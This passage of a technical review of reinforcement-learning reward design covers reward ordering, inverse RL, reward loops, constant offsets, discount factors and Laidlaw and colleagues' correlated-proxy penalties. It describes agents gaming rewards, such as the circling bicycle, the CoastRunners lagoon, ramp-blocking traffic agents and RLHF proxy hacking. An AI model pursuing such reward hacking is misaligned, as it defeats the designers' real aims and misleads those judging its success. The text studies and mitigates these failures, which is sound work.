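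The model omits a few details. Drinking takes a step, and the last bite before a walk to the water leaves the agent fed but thirsty, which P25 scored at −0.35 instead of 1. An agent waiting at the water may also get thirsty now and then, which makes staying slightly worse. The run ends after 200 steps, and the participants' discount factors may have changed the comparison. If later rewards keep nearly their full weight, the corrections are too small to change the prediction for P23 at 3 or 9 steps. P25's advantage at 3 steps is smaller, about 2.2 per round, and the drinking steps and the last bite could eliminate it. The model is not enough to determine whether P25's function works in any layout.

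The same formula gives the highest b a designer could choose for each distance. The distances below are the shortest and longest in the two grids participants used.

| Distance | Thirsty steps per meal | Highest b if a = −0.05 | Highest b if a = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 15.8 | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| 16 | 44.0 | 0.14 | −0.63 |

The limit tightens quickly with distance. This fits the submissions, which failed in opposite corners more often on the large grid than on the small one, although the groups were small and had different participants.

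The last column is less intuitive. If a designer sets a to −1 to discourage thirst, the agent can avoid the penalty most reliably by never leaving the water, so a harsher penalty requires a lower b. P23 noticed this during the session and said that a negative reward for being hungry and thirsty "makes it worse".

### Same order, different behaviour

If P23 had kept the same order of states but lowered the two middle scores from 0.5 to 0.1, the model's limit would have risen from 6.1 steps to about 18, enough for every layout in either grid. Even P25's order, which ranks being free of thirst above being fed, gives the right behaviour if the four rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.05 and 1, in the order used earlier for the task metric, which makes the limit about 22 steps.

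Rewriting the return in terms of gaps shows what an order leaves open. With three levels of reward, a at the bottom, b in the middle and 1 at the top,

mean reward per step = a + (b − a) × (share of time above the bottom level) + (1 − b) × (share of time at the top level).

At a distance of 9 in the simple model, the commuting agent spends 68% of its time above the bottom level and 36% at the top, while an agent at the water spends 100% above the bottom and none at the top. A ranking establishes only that reward rises from each level to the next, not by how much, so it can't determine which policy earns more. If one policy were ahead on both measures, it would earn more under any rewards with that order, and the designer could safely work from a ranking.

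A reward function with only two levels has one gap between them, and the size of that gap does not matter when all runs have the same length. This is why grading states only as fed or hungry works in Hungry Thirsty. A third level adds a second gap, and the ratio between the two gaps matters. Each further level adds another ratio that the designer has to get right.

Some researchers have tried to work with rankings directly. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes Weng's version of the Markov decision process, in which states can only be compared. The feedback doesn't show how large a difference is, so rewards can't be meaningfully added. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead presents a method that tracks how often the agent can expect to receive each level of reward. This is a visitation over levels, and the designer still needs a rule for comparing a policy that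 gets more of the best and more of the worst with one that stays in the middle. Numerical rewards are one such rule, so a designer who writes them chooses a trade-off, even if unintentionally.

Karwowski and colleagues treat a reward function as a vector in the space of visit counts. They first remove any part of the vector that adds the same amount to every policy's return. Two reward functions then rank all policies the same way if and only if their remaining vectors point in the same direction. The ratios between the rewards determine that direction, so changing one reward can turn the vector enough to make a different policy optimal, even if the ranking of states stays the same.

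Karwowski and colleagues also tested what happens to an agent on the way to the wrong corner of the polytope. Across grid worlds, branching trees and environments with random transitions, they blended a randomly drawn true reward function with another random one, trained agents on the blend, and measured the true return as the agents optimised harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. They explain that an agent's path through the polytope can raise the return on both reward functions for a while before it starts to lower the true return. Because the reward functions were random, this percentage is a poor guide to how often human designers meet the problem. The result does suggest a risk in designing rewards by trial and error, since a designer who stops checking at the peak would mistake a faulty reward function for a good one.

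### The rewards that make a policy optimal

One can also start from observed behaviour and infer a reward function that would produce it. For this problem, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state and the policy π always takes the action π(s) in state s. The policy is optimal if no other action is better in any state. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out. What remains is a condition on where the actions lead:

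mean of V(s′) after taking π(s) ≥ mean of V(s′) after taking a, for every state s and action a.

V is the value of the next state when the agent follows π afterwards. By the visitation formula, this value is itself a weighted sum of the rewards, with the discounted visits from s′ onward as weights. Every condition is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. In matrix form, which Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the inequalities are

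(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where R is the list of rewards, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those under action a. The inverse matrix counts discounted visits to each state from each starting state. With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities.

The commuting condition has the same form. Writing e for the reward while eating, it becomes

10e + da − (10 + d)b > 0.

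The coefficients are the differences in visits between the two strategies. Per round, the commuter spends 10 more steps fed, d more steps thirsty and 10 + d fewer steps hungry but not thirsty. The inequality compares two complete strategies, whereas each of Ng and Russell's inequalities considers a single change of action.

A set of linear inequalities usually has many solutions. Multiplying a valid reward function by a positive number gives another valid one, and so does averaging two valid ones for the same environment. Rewards that are zero everywhere also satisfy every inequality, because they make all policies equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and suggest choosing rewards that separate the desired policy from its competitors as widely as possible.

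For some policies, only constant reward functions make them optimal, and these are not useful because they make every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio describe a class of problems in which no non-zero reward function makes the chosen policy optimal. This is slightly too strong, since a non-zero constant reward would do so in their setting. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

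### Could the designer just choose better numbers?

Bad choices of numbers partly explain what went wrong for P23 and P25. Valid choices exist in Hungry Thirsty, 14 of the 30 participants found one, and shaping doesn't have to spoil a reward function. Booth and colleagues report that Singh, Lewis and Barto's best reward function for a continuing version of the task gave −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry and not thirsty, 1 for fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. It rewards drinking a little, but the gap of 0.04 between the two hungry states is so small that, in the model with aborted trips, commuting is still the better policy up to about 25 steps.

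Nobody could tell from how desirable the four conditions are that a gap of 0.04 is safe and one of 0.55 isn't, because that also depends on the transition probabilities, which appear in every inequality above. If the chance of getting thirsty were 0.2 per step instead of 0.1, P23 would have no reason to judge the four conditions differently, but P23's limit would drop from 6.1 steps to 2.9, and the function would fail even where food and water are closest.

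A designer who knows the environment completely can solve the inequalities by computer. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that find a suitable reward function for a given environment and task, or show that none exists. But a designer who knows that much could often compute the desired policy directly. In most applications, the agent has to learn because nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance.

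Estimating those probabilities from data helps only if the inequalities hold by a comfortable margin. Komanduru and Honorio define this margin, β, as the smallest amount by which any inequality holds after the rewards are scaled to a standard size. Their bound on the number of samples that guarantees a correct reward function grows in proportion to n²log(nk)/β², so halving the margin quadruples the bound. If the margin is zero, no finite sample is enough. In the simple model, P23's function has such a thin margin that its lead of 0.05 per round disappears if the agent needs one extra thirsty step to drink.

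The same reward function also has to work for every placement of food and water, and each placement changes the transitions and so adds its own inequalities to satisfy. In the commuting model, a reward function that works for the longest walk also works for shorter ones, so a designer could find the worst layout and tune for it. Real tasks seldom have a single worst case that covers the rest, and a designer who tunes by watching agents sees only the layouts that happen to come up.

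Using the task metric as the reward avoids this work. The return then counts fed steps in every layout and at every rate of thirst, so the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the task. The designer needs to know what is worth counting, but not how far apart the corners are. The agent may take longer to learn from this reward, and a designer who adds rewards for drinking to speed up learning has to consider the walking distances again.

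## Loops, early endings and the effect of adding a constant

Every run of Hungry Thirsty lasts 200 steps, so the agent can only choose what to do in them. In most tasks, the agent also affects how long the run lasts. In a driving task, for example, the car stops collecting rewards once it arrives or crashes. The agent can then raise its return by prolonging a run that earns positive rewards or by ending a run early when it earns negative ones, whether or not this helps with the task.

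### The arithmetic of a reward loop

A reward loop is a cycle of states that pays net positive reward each time round, so an agent can keep collecting without finishing the task. Suppose a robot stands at a junction. One path is a loop that pays 1 every ten steps and leads back to the junction. The other leads to a goal that pays 10 after ten steps and ends the run. With a discount factor of γ, the two paths are worth

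loop = γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰)

goal = 10γ¹⁰.

| Discount factor | Loop | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 99.5 | 9.9 |

The more far-sighted agent loops. Looping forever is worth 1/(1 − γ¹⁰) times as much as a single lap, which is about 1.5 laps at γ = 0.9 and 10.5 laps at γ = 0.99. The goal is worth ten laps, so looping is worth more than reaching the goal once γ passes about 0.9895.

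A penalty on each step works better against looping than a larger reward for the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the total reward for a lap is zero, and any larger penalty makes it negative. The goal reward would have to exceed 100 at γ = 0.999, and without discounting no goal reward is large enough.

### Loops that agents have found

The shortest possible loop on Knox's grid, which gives +1 for each move towards the goal, is to step back and forth between C and B. Starting from C, the loop has a return of γ/(1 − γ²), against 1 for finishing, so looping is better whenever γ is above about 0.618. Knox asks his audience whether an agent that maximises its return on this grid will ever finish. He specifies no discounting, so it will not. The designer expected the agent to step from B to C once, but the agent collects the reward for that step repeatedly. A step penalty would help here too.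 A loop needs a step away from the goal for every step towards it, so with −1 per step and a bonus b for each step towards the goal, each such pair of steps earns b − 2, which is positive only if b is above 2.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered the same fault in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards each time it rode the half of the circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

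Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and every metre of approach earns a reward of 1. Riding straight there earns 1,000. A lap with a radius of 20 metres earns 40 for about 126 metres of riding, so the circling bicycle matches the straight ride after 25 laps, or just over 3 kilometres, and can keep earning reward after that. The best plan under this rule would be to ride nearly to the goal and circle there. The agent probably circled near the start because that was the first loop it found.

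A better learner might therefore have made the fault harder to see, since it would have looked successful for most of the ride. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may exploit a small mistake in an intricate way that a weaker one would not find.

The balancing stage had gone well with a simpler reward. In the Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) explained that the agent learned to balance using only a penalty for falling, after about 500 falls on average. Randløv wrote that a trainer need only specify which states are good and which to avoid. That was enough for balancing because the whole task was to avoid one state. Facing the goal is also a good state, but the agent could return to it any number of times.

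The best-known loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets that a racing boat would pass only once. It timed its laps to arrive as the targets reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

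Krakovna and colleagues classify the points as a badly designed shaping reward. The points do have that effect, but they were the game's own score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. A designer can therefore create a reward loop by adopting an existing measure, without adding any hints. People who train agents by praising them can also create loops. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced several well-known faults in shaping to rewards that are not based on changes in a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state.

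### Adding a constant

Charging 0.1 per step is the same as adding −0.1 to every reward. Adding a constant looks harmless because it leaves the gaps between states unchanged. But if T is the number of steps in a trajectory, adding c to every reward gives a new return of

G′(τ) = (r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = G(τ) + cT.

Adding a constant c to every reward adds cT to the undiscounted return of a trajectory with T steps. If all possible trajectories from a state are equally long, this doesn't change their order by return. If two trajectories differ in length, some value of c will reverse their order, because c times the difference in length can outweigh any difference in return. With discounting, the added amount is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T. Multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves the order even when lengths differ.

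Knox points out that the condition holds for tasks that never end and for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but not for typical tasks with goal or failure states. The six-cell grid has a goal state, so the condition fails there. With a reward of −1 per step, the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. Adding 1 to each reward makes every return zero, so all policies are equally good. Adding 2 makes the reward 1 per step, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

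The earlier result that discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ) still holds if an ended run is treated as continuing forever in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where every reward is 0. Adding c to every state, including the absorbing one, raises all returns equally. The constant causes problems when it raises the other rewards but leaves the absorbing state at 0. In a task that can end, the sign of a reward therefore matters, because a step is better than having finished if its reward is positive and worse if it is negative.

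### When failing quickly pays

A robot stands 15 steps from a goal with a reward of 10 and one step from a pit with a reward of −3, and reaching either ends the run. The designer also subtracts 1 per step to discourage dawdling. Jumping into the pit then gives a return of −3 − 1 = −4, which is higher than the 10 − 15 = −5 for reaching the goal.

The table shows the same task with different constants added, without discounting.

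| Reward per step | Goal | Pit | Wandering for 100 steps | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −4 | −100 | Pit |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −50 | Goal |
| 0 | 10 | −3 | 0 | Goal |
| +1 | 25 | −2 | 100 | Wandering |

In every row the goal is good and the pit is bad, so a designer who graded only outcomes would see no difference between the rows. The safe range also depends on the robot's distance from the goal. With a penalty of 1 per step, the pit is better for any robot more than 14 steps from the goal, so a reward function that works from one starting point can fail from another.

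Agents may choose the pit even when the goal is close enough to be worth reaching. Until a learner has found the goal, its experience consists of long runs that lose many points and short runs that lose 4. It may settle on the short runs before it receives the goal's reward of 10.

Reward functions for self-driving cars can also combine a penalty per step with rewards for how the episode ends. Knox lists a published example by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections, which gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Without discounting, the penalty for a collision equals that for 1,000 steps of waiting, so a car that could never find a gap would eventually do better to crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 1, so crashing is no longer better.

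In another example, by Wang and colleagues, the penalty depends on how a run ends. It is 50 points for a collision or running out of time, 10 for a red-light violation, and 1 for ending in the wrong lane. Ignoring the rewards along the way, a car that is bound to run out of time would lose 49 fewer points by ending its run in the wrong lane. The reward function creates this incentive, but a trained car might never discover it.

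### Survival bonuses

A survival bonus is a positive reward for every step on which the agent has not failed. It suits tasks such as balancing, where the aim is to last longer. With a discount factor γ below 1, a single penalty for falling has the same effect. A penalty of 1 after T steps contributes −γ^T to the return, so later falls reduce the return less. A bonus of 1 − γ on each of the T steps before the fall adds up to 1 − γ^T. The two returns differ by 1 on every run, so they rank all runs identically.

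A survival bonus encourages an agent to delay finishing its task if finishing ends the run. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by letting the run continue after the robot arrives. The robot earns a survival reward for staying on the trail, a further reward while driving, and a larger one for standing still in the target zone. Each run has a fixed length unless the robot enters a forbidden area, in which case the run ends early and the robot loses the rewards it could still have earned.

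Suppose driving gives a total reward of 2 per step and standing at the target gives 3. In a run of 100 steps, arriving after 40 gives a return of 80 + 180 = 260, while arriving after 50 gives 100 + 150 = 250. Each step saved adds 1 to the return, so the reward function needs no term for time. Discounting weakens this incentive when the target is far away. At γ = 0.99, the value used for the robot, saving a step adds about 0.67 to the discounted return if the target is 40 steps away and 0.007 if it is 500 steps away, so over long distances the robot has to rely on the driving reward.

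Adversarial imitation learning can introduce a survival bonus unintentionally. It trains an agent to copy a demonstrator, using a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrator. The agent's reward increases with D. A reward of −log(1 − D) is always positive and so favours long runs, whereas log D is always negative and favours short ones. Even a perfect copy, with D at one half throughout, receives 0.69 per step under the first reward and −0.69 under the second.

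If the demonstrator walks to a door and stops, the positive version therefore encourages the agent to loiter in front of the door. The negative version encourages an agent that should stay upright to fall. Both incentives arise because the absorbing state has a reward of 0 while the discriminator sets all the others, not because of the demonstrations. The designer can correct this by adding the absorbing state to the demonstrator's data and letting the discriminator score it too. Stopping then earns the reward the discriminator learns for it, and all runs are equally long.

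### Time limits

A time limit makes runs equally long only if a run that finishes early keeps earning rewards until the limit, as in the trail race. Otherwise, the agent may need to know how much time is left. If the robot at the junction has exactly 100 steps and rewards aren't discounted, going straight to the goal earns 10, and so does looping until time runs out. The best plan is to loop nine times and use the last ten steps to reach the goal, for a total of 19. The robot can't follow this plan if its state doesn't include the time left, because its tenth visit to the junction looks the same as its first.

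Other time limits have nothing to do with the task. A designer may stop each training run after 200 steps just to restart the simulator, even though the finished agent should keep going. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 for each step it stays balanced, with γ = 0.99. If it never falls, its upright posture has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every step. If the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, the same posture has a value of 87 on the first step and 1 on the last, and the agent's estimates blend these values.

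To avoid this, the algorithm should add the discounted estimate of the next state's value, γV(s′), at the cut-off, as it does at any other step. It should use 0 only when the bicycle has fallen. If the time limit is part of the task, the value after the limit is also 0, and the state should include the time remaining.

### Why a good proxy stops working

OpenAI's assumption about the boat race was reasonable for human players. They pass the targets as they race round the course, so scores and good racing presumably go together in the states they visit. But training took the agent to the lagoon, where it could score without making any progress.

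Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, which represents the behaviour a designer has in mind, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

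One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed means less commuting time. But agents trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let the motorway flow freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

Some invented numbers show how good such a proxy can look:

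| Situation | Share of time, base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast traffic | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Blocked ramp | 0.1% | 2 | −10 |

The correlation here is 0.78, and a designer would expect to see a blocked ramp only about once in a thousand observations. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always keeps the ramp blocked.

### How far visitation can safely move

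Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of damage. Scale visitation so that it adds up to 1, and measure how far a policy's visitation d has moved from the base policy's visitation d₀ by the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = sum over states and actions of (d − d₀)²/d₀.

Dividing by d₀ makes it expensive to move time into situations that the base policy rarely enters. Now express gains in mean reward over the base policy in standard deviations, as measured under the base policy. Then

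true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a leftover part with variance 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visitation can raise the mean of the leftover part by at most the square-root term. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

In the invented example, a policy that spends all its time in fast traffic has a proxy gain of 0.99 and a χ² of about 1. The square-root term is 0.63, so the inequality guarantees a true gain of at least 0.47, and the actual gain is 0.85. Keeping the ramp blocked has a larger proxy gain, 2.99, but its χ² is 999 and its square-root term is 19.9, so the inequality does not guarantee any true gain for that policy.

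This suggests training an agent on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty should be larger when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may never rise above zero, even when a better policy exists. In that case the penalty can still prevent reward hacking, but the designer has no proof of an improvement.

### Visitation or action probabilities

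Developers already apply a related penalty in RLHF, which fine-tunes a language model on a reward function learned from human preferences. They penalise the model when its action probabilities differ from the original model's, usually measuring the difference by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty can miss the change that matters in longer tasks, because small differences in action add up.

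In one of their proofs, Laidlaw and colleagues consider an agent in a good state that has a small chance, at each step, of leaving it forever. If γ is 0.99, the base policy leaves with a probability of 1% per step and a second policy leaves with a probability of 2%, then the second policy's discounted visits to the good state are about a third lower, even though the action probabilities differ by only one percentage point. By choosing the numbers suitably, they show that almost any penalty on action probabilities can allow a policy that is worse than the base policy.

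In their glucose simulator, a more practical example, the agent doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the base policy's, but the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visitation increases directly in response to that drift.

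Visitation is harder to measure than action probabilities, because no formula gives how often the agent will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to distinguish the agent's visits from the base policy's, much as in adversarial imitation learning, and use it to estimate the ratio of the two visitation frequencies. They then subtract from each reward a penalty that grows with this ratio. A reward loop becomes less attractive the more the agent uses it, because each extra visit raises the ratio and so the penalty.

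### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments, including traffic and glucose. In a pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler where all the plants appear watered. For RLHF, the proxy was a small learned reward model, and the true reward was a larger, more robust one.

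They trained agents with several penalties at a range of strengths, using five random seeds for each. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visitation | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
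| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every environment, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy, and optimising it with the visitation penalty did better. The visitation penalty improved on the base policy by much more than the action penalty did in the glucose and tomato environments. In the pandemic environment, it achieved only a small part of the gain from training on the true reward.

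The results also depended on which visits were counted. The figures above are based on visits to state-action pairs. When Laidlaw and colleagues counted visits to states alone, the χ² version scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than both action penalties they tried. The KL version scored −1.34, with a very large spread between seeds.

A designer may also struggle to reproduce these results, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best strength for each penalty, and someone with only a proxy can't do that. The visitation penalties also performed well over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties, so their advantage does not depend entirely on this choice. The theory also gives a formula for the strength, but it requires an estimate of r, and hence some data on the true reward.

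RLHF has only one χ² figure because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. A chatbot gives one response to a prompt it did not choose, so only its choice of response can change its visitation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, for KL divergence, the two kinds of penalty are still the same if each word or part of a word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of choices leads to any given text. The two kinds can differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its choices then affect what it sees next. The difference between KL and χ² in the RLHF row is 0.13, which is smaller than the spread between seeds for the KL penalty.

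All of these tests began with a reasonable base policy, but the 1998 cyclist had none to stay close to. Because χ² divides by the base policy's visitation, it is infinite for any policy that enters a state the base policy never visits. If the base policy always fell off near the start, the penalty for reaching the goal would be infinite.

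## How far ahead the sum looks

With the same rewards, the robot at the junction preferred the goal at γ = 0.9 and the loop at γ = 0.99. Choosing γ is therefore part of defining the task, even if γ is listed with training settings such as the learning rate.

Knox gives a very small example. An agent stands in state s between two loops, each two steps long. The left loop pays 1 on the first step and 0 on the second. The right loop pays 0 and then 2. Going round forever, the agent earns

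left = 1/(1 − γ²)

right = 2γ/(1 − γ²).

The right loop is better when γ is above 0.5. It gives twice as much reward per lap regardless of γ, so an agent with γ = 0.4 gives up half the available reward to get the other half one step sooner.

### How long a reward keeps its weight

Knox advises designers to calculate how long a reward takes to lose 90% of its weight. The number of steps k solves γᵏ = 0.1, so k = log 0.1 / log γ. Self-driving software often works in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives these times:

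| Discount factor | Steps to 10% | Time to 10% | Time to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 229 | 22.9 seconds | 45.8 seconds |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | about 4 minutes | about 8 minutes |

At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a crash one minute away is discounted to only 0.24% of its full value. Cutting 1 − γ tenfold makes a penalty take about ten times as long to shrink to the same fraction, so small changes in γ near 1 matter. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) notes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10%.

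The times also depend on the length of a step. If an engineer halves the step to 0.05 seconds and leaves γ at 0.99, a reward loses 90% of its weight in 11.5 seconds instead of 22.9. Keeping the old horizon requires raising γ to √0.99, about 0.995.

Some tasks come with a discount factor. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give as examples interest on money and outside events that might end the run. If a run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability γᵗ, so the expected plain sum equals the discounted return. For the car, γ = 0.99 would describe drives that last ten seconds on average. Real drives last much longer, so a designer needs another reason to use 0.99.

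### The task's discount factor and the learner's

Knox separates two discount factors that often share one symbol. The task's discount factor defines the return by which people judge a policy. The learner's discount factor is an algorithm setting that may be lower to make training more stable. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox had seen, the learner's factor was usually at most 0.99 and never above 0.999. In the Hungry Thirsty study, each participant chose a single γ for both purposes.

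A lower γ improves stability because errors in the estimated values shrink faster. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but may take about 2,300 at γ = 0.999. A lower γ also makes the estimates less noisy, since they depend less on distant random events, but it biases them towards early rewards.

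For tasks that end, Knox recommends defining the task's return without discounting, even if the learning algorithm uses it. He argues that people don't judge outcomes by exponential discounting and that it makes returns harder to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a walk of 100 steps has a return of −63.4, while an even chance of 1 or 199 steps has an expected return of −43.7. Both average 100 steps, but discounting favors the gamble, which the designer probably never intended.

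### Why a short horizon can help with little data

A lower γ in the learner can also produce a better policy by the task's own measure. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate the transition probabilities from data and then compute the best policy for that model. If an agent has tried an action twice and reached a good state both times, the model gives that result a probability of 1. An agent that plans far ahead can build a long plan on several such chance results. An agent with γ = 0 ignores transitions, so errors in the estimated probabilities can't mislead it.

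Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting and count the policies that the data are used to choose among. For fixed rewards, these are the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies, provided that the highest immediate reward is not the same in every state.

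They also prove a bound on the loss, meaning the largest shortfall in value from any state, measured by the task's discount factor. Write H for 1/(1 − γ) with the task's discount factor and h for the same quantity with the learner's. These are rough horizons in steps. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the bound simplifies to

loss ≤ R_max × [(H − h) + 2εh²],

with high probability. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards, and the second is the cost of trusting an estimated model. The error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples for each state and action, and grows slowly with the number of candidate policies. If ε is held fixed, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4ε), so four times as much data roughly doubles the best horizon.

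The bound is too loose for choosing γ in practice. With H = 100, 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, bringing ε down to 0.01 can take about 68,000 samples for each state and action. Even then, the bound on the loss is 87.5 times R_max, compared with a worst possible loss of 100 times R_max.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of that size, with a task discount factor of 0.99, and gave the learner between 5 and 50 runs of ten random actions each. The learner's best γ averaged less than about 0.65 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data grew. Since no single γ was best for every amount of data, they also tried holding back part of the data, building a model from it, and choosing the γ whose policy scored best in that model. This did nearly as well as the best fixed γ at each amount of data.

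These environments probably favour short horizons. Each action leads at random to one of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice should fade within a few steps. In the two-loop task, by contrast, a learner with γ = 0.4 picks the wrong loop however much data it has. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a term to the training loss that restrains overfitting. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on the amount of data, its distribution and its mixing rate, which is how quickly the agent's state stops depending on where it began.

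### The case against discounting tasks that never end

Designers usually discount rewards in tasks that have no natural end, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that this leaves the task badly defined. Their argument has four steps:

1. The usual definition says that a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state.
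2. If the agent can store a separate choice for each state, such a policy always exists.
3. Large tasks have too many states for that. The agent needs function approximation, such as a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states, and usually cannot represent the optimal policy.
4. Of the policies it can represent, each usually has a higher value than its rivals in some states and a lower value in others. The definition then names none of them as the best.

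Suppose a network cannot tell two junctions apart. Going left is worth 10 from the first junction and 0 from the second, and going right is worth the reverse. Choosing at random is worth 5 at both. None of these three policies is best at both junctions.

The designer could give each state a weight and maximise the weighted average of the values. Naik and colleagues argue that weighting by the starting states gives too much importance to the beginning of a task that never ends, since the agent may never see those states again. Any other fixed weights would be extra information that someone has to supply, and would in effect define a different task.

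The remaining candidate is the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. If the agent's state follows those shares now, it follows them at every later step too, so the expected reward is the same number r̄ each time. The weighted average value is then

r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ).

For a fixed γ, this ranks policies only by r̄, the average reward per step, so the choice of γ does not affect the ranking. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise r̄ directly.

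The paper's title claims slightly too much, because the expected return J(π) from a fixed set of starting states does give every policy a single number. The stronger objection is that this number measures the wrong thing. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the first minute would account for almost the whole score of a controller meant to run for years. That objection is weaker when the discount describes something real, such as a chance that the owner will shut the controller down.

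### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Average reward uses the visitation formula, but weights each state's reward by the long-run share of time spent there instead of by discounted visits. The left loop averages 0.5 per step and the right loop averages 1, so the right loop is better.

It may seem to follow from the cancellation of γ that any discounted algorithm also maximises average reward. At γ = 0.4 the two loops show why this is wrong:

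| Loop | Value at s | Value halfway round | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.19 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Right | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.67 |

The mean for the right loop is twice the mean for the left, and the same is true of the average rewards. But Q-learning chooses at s by comparing the values there, which are 1.19 for left and 0.95 for right, so it goes left. γ therefore changes which policy algorithms of this kind are meant to find.

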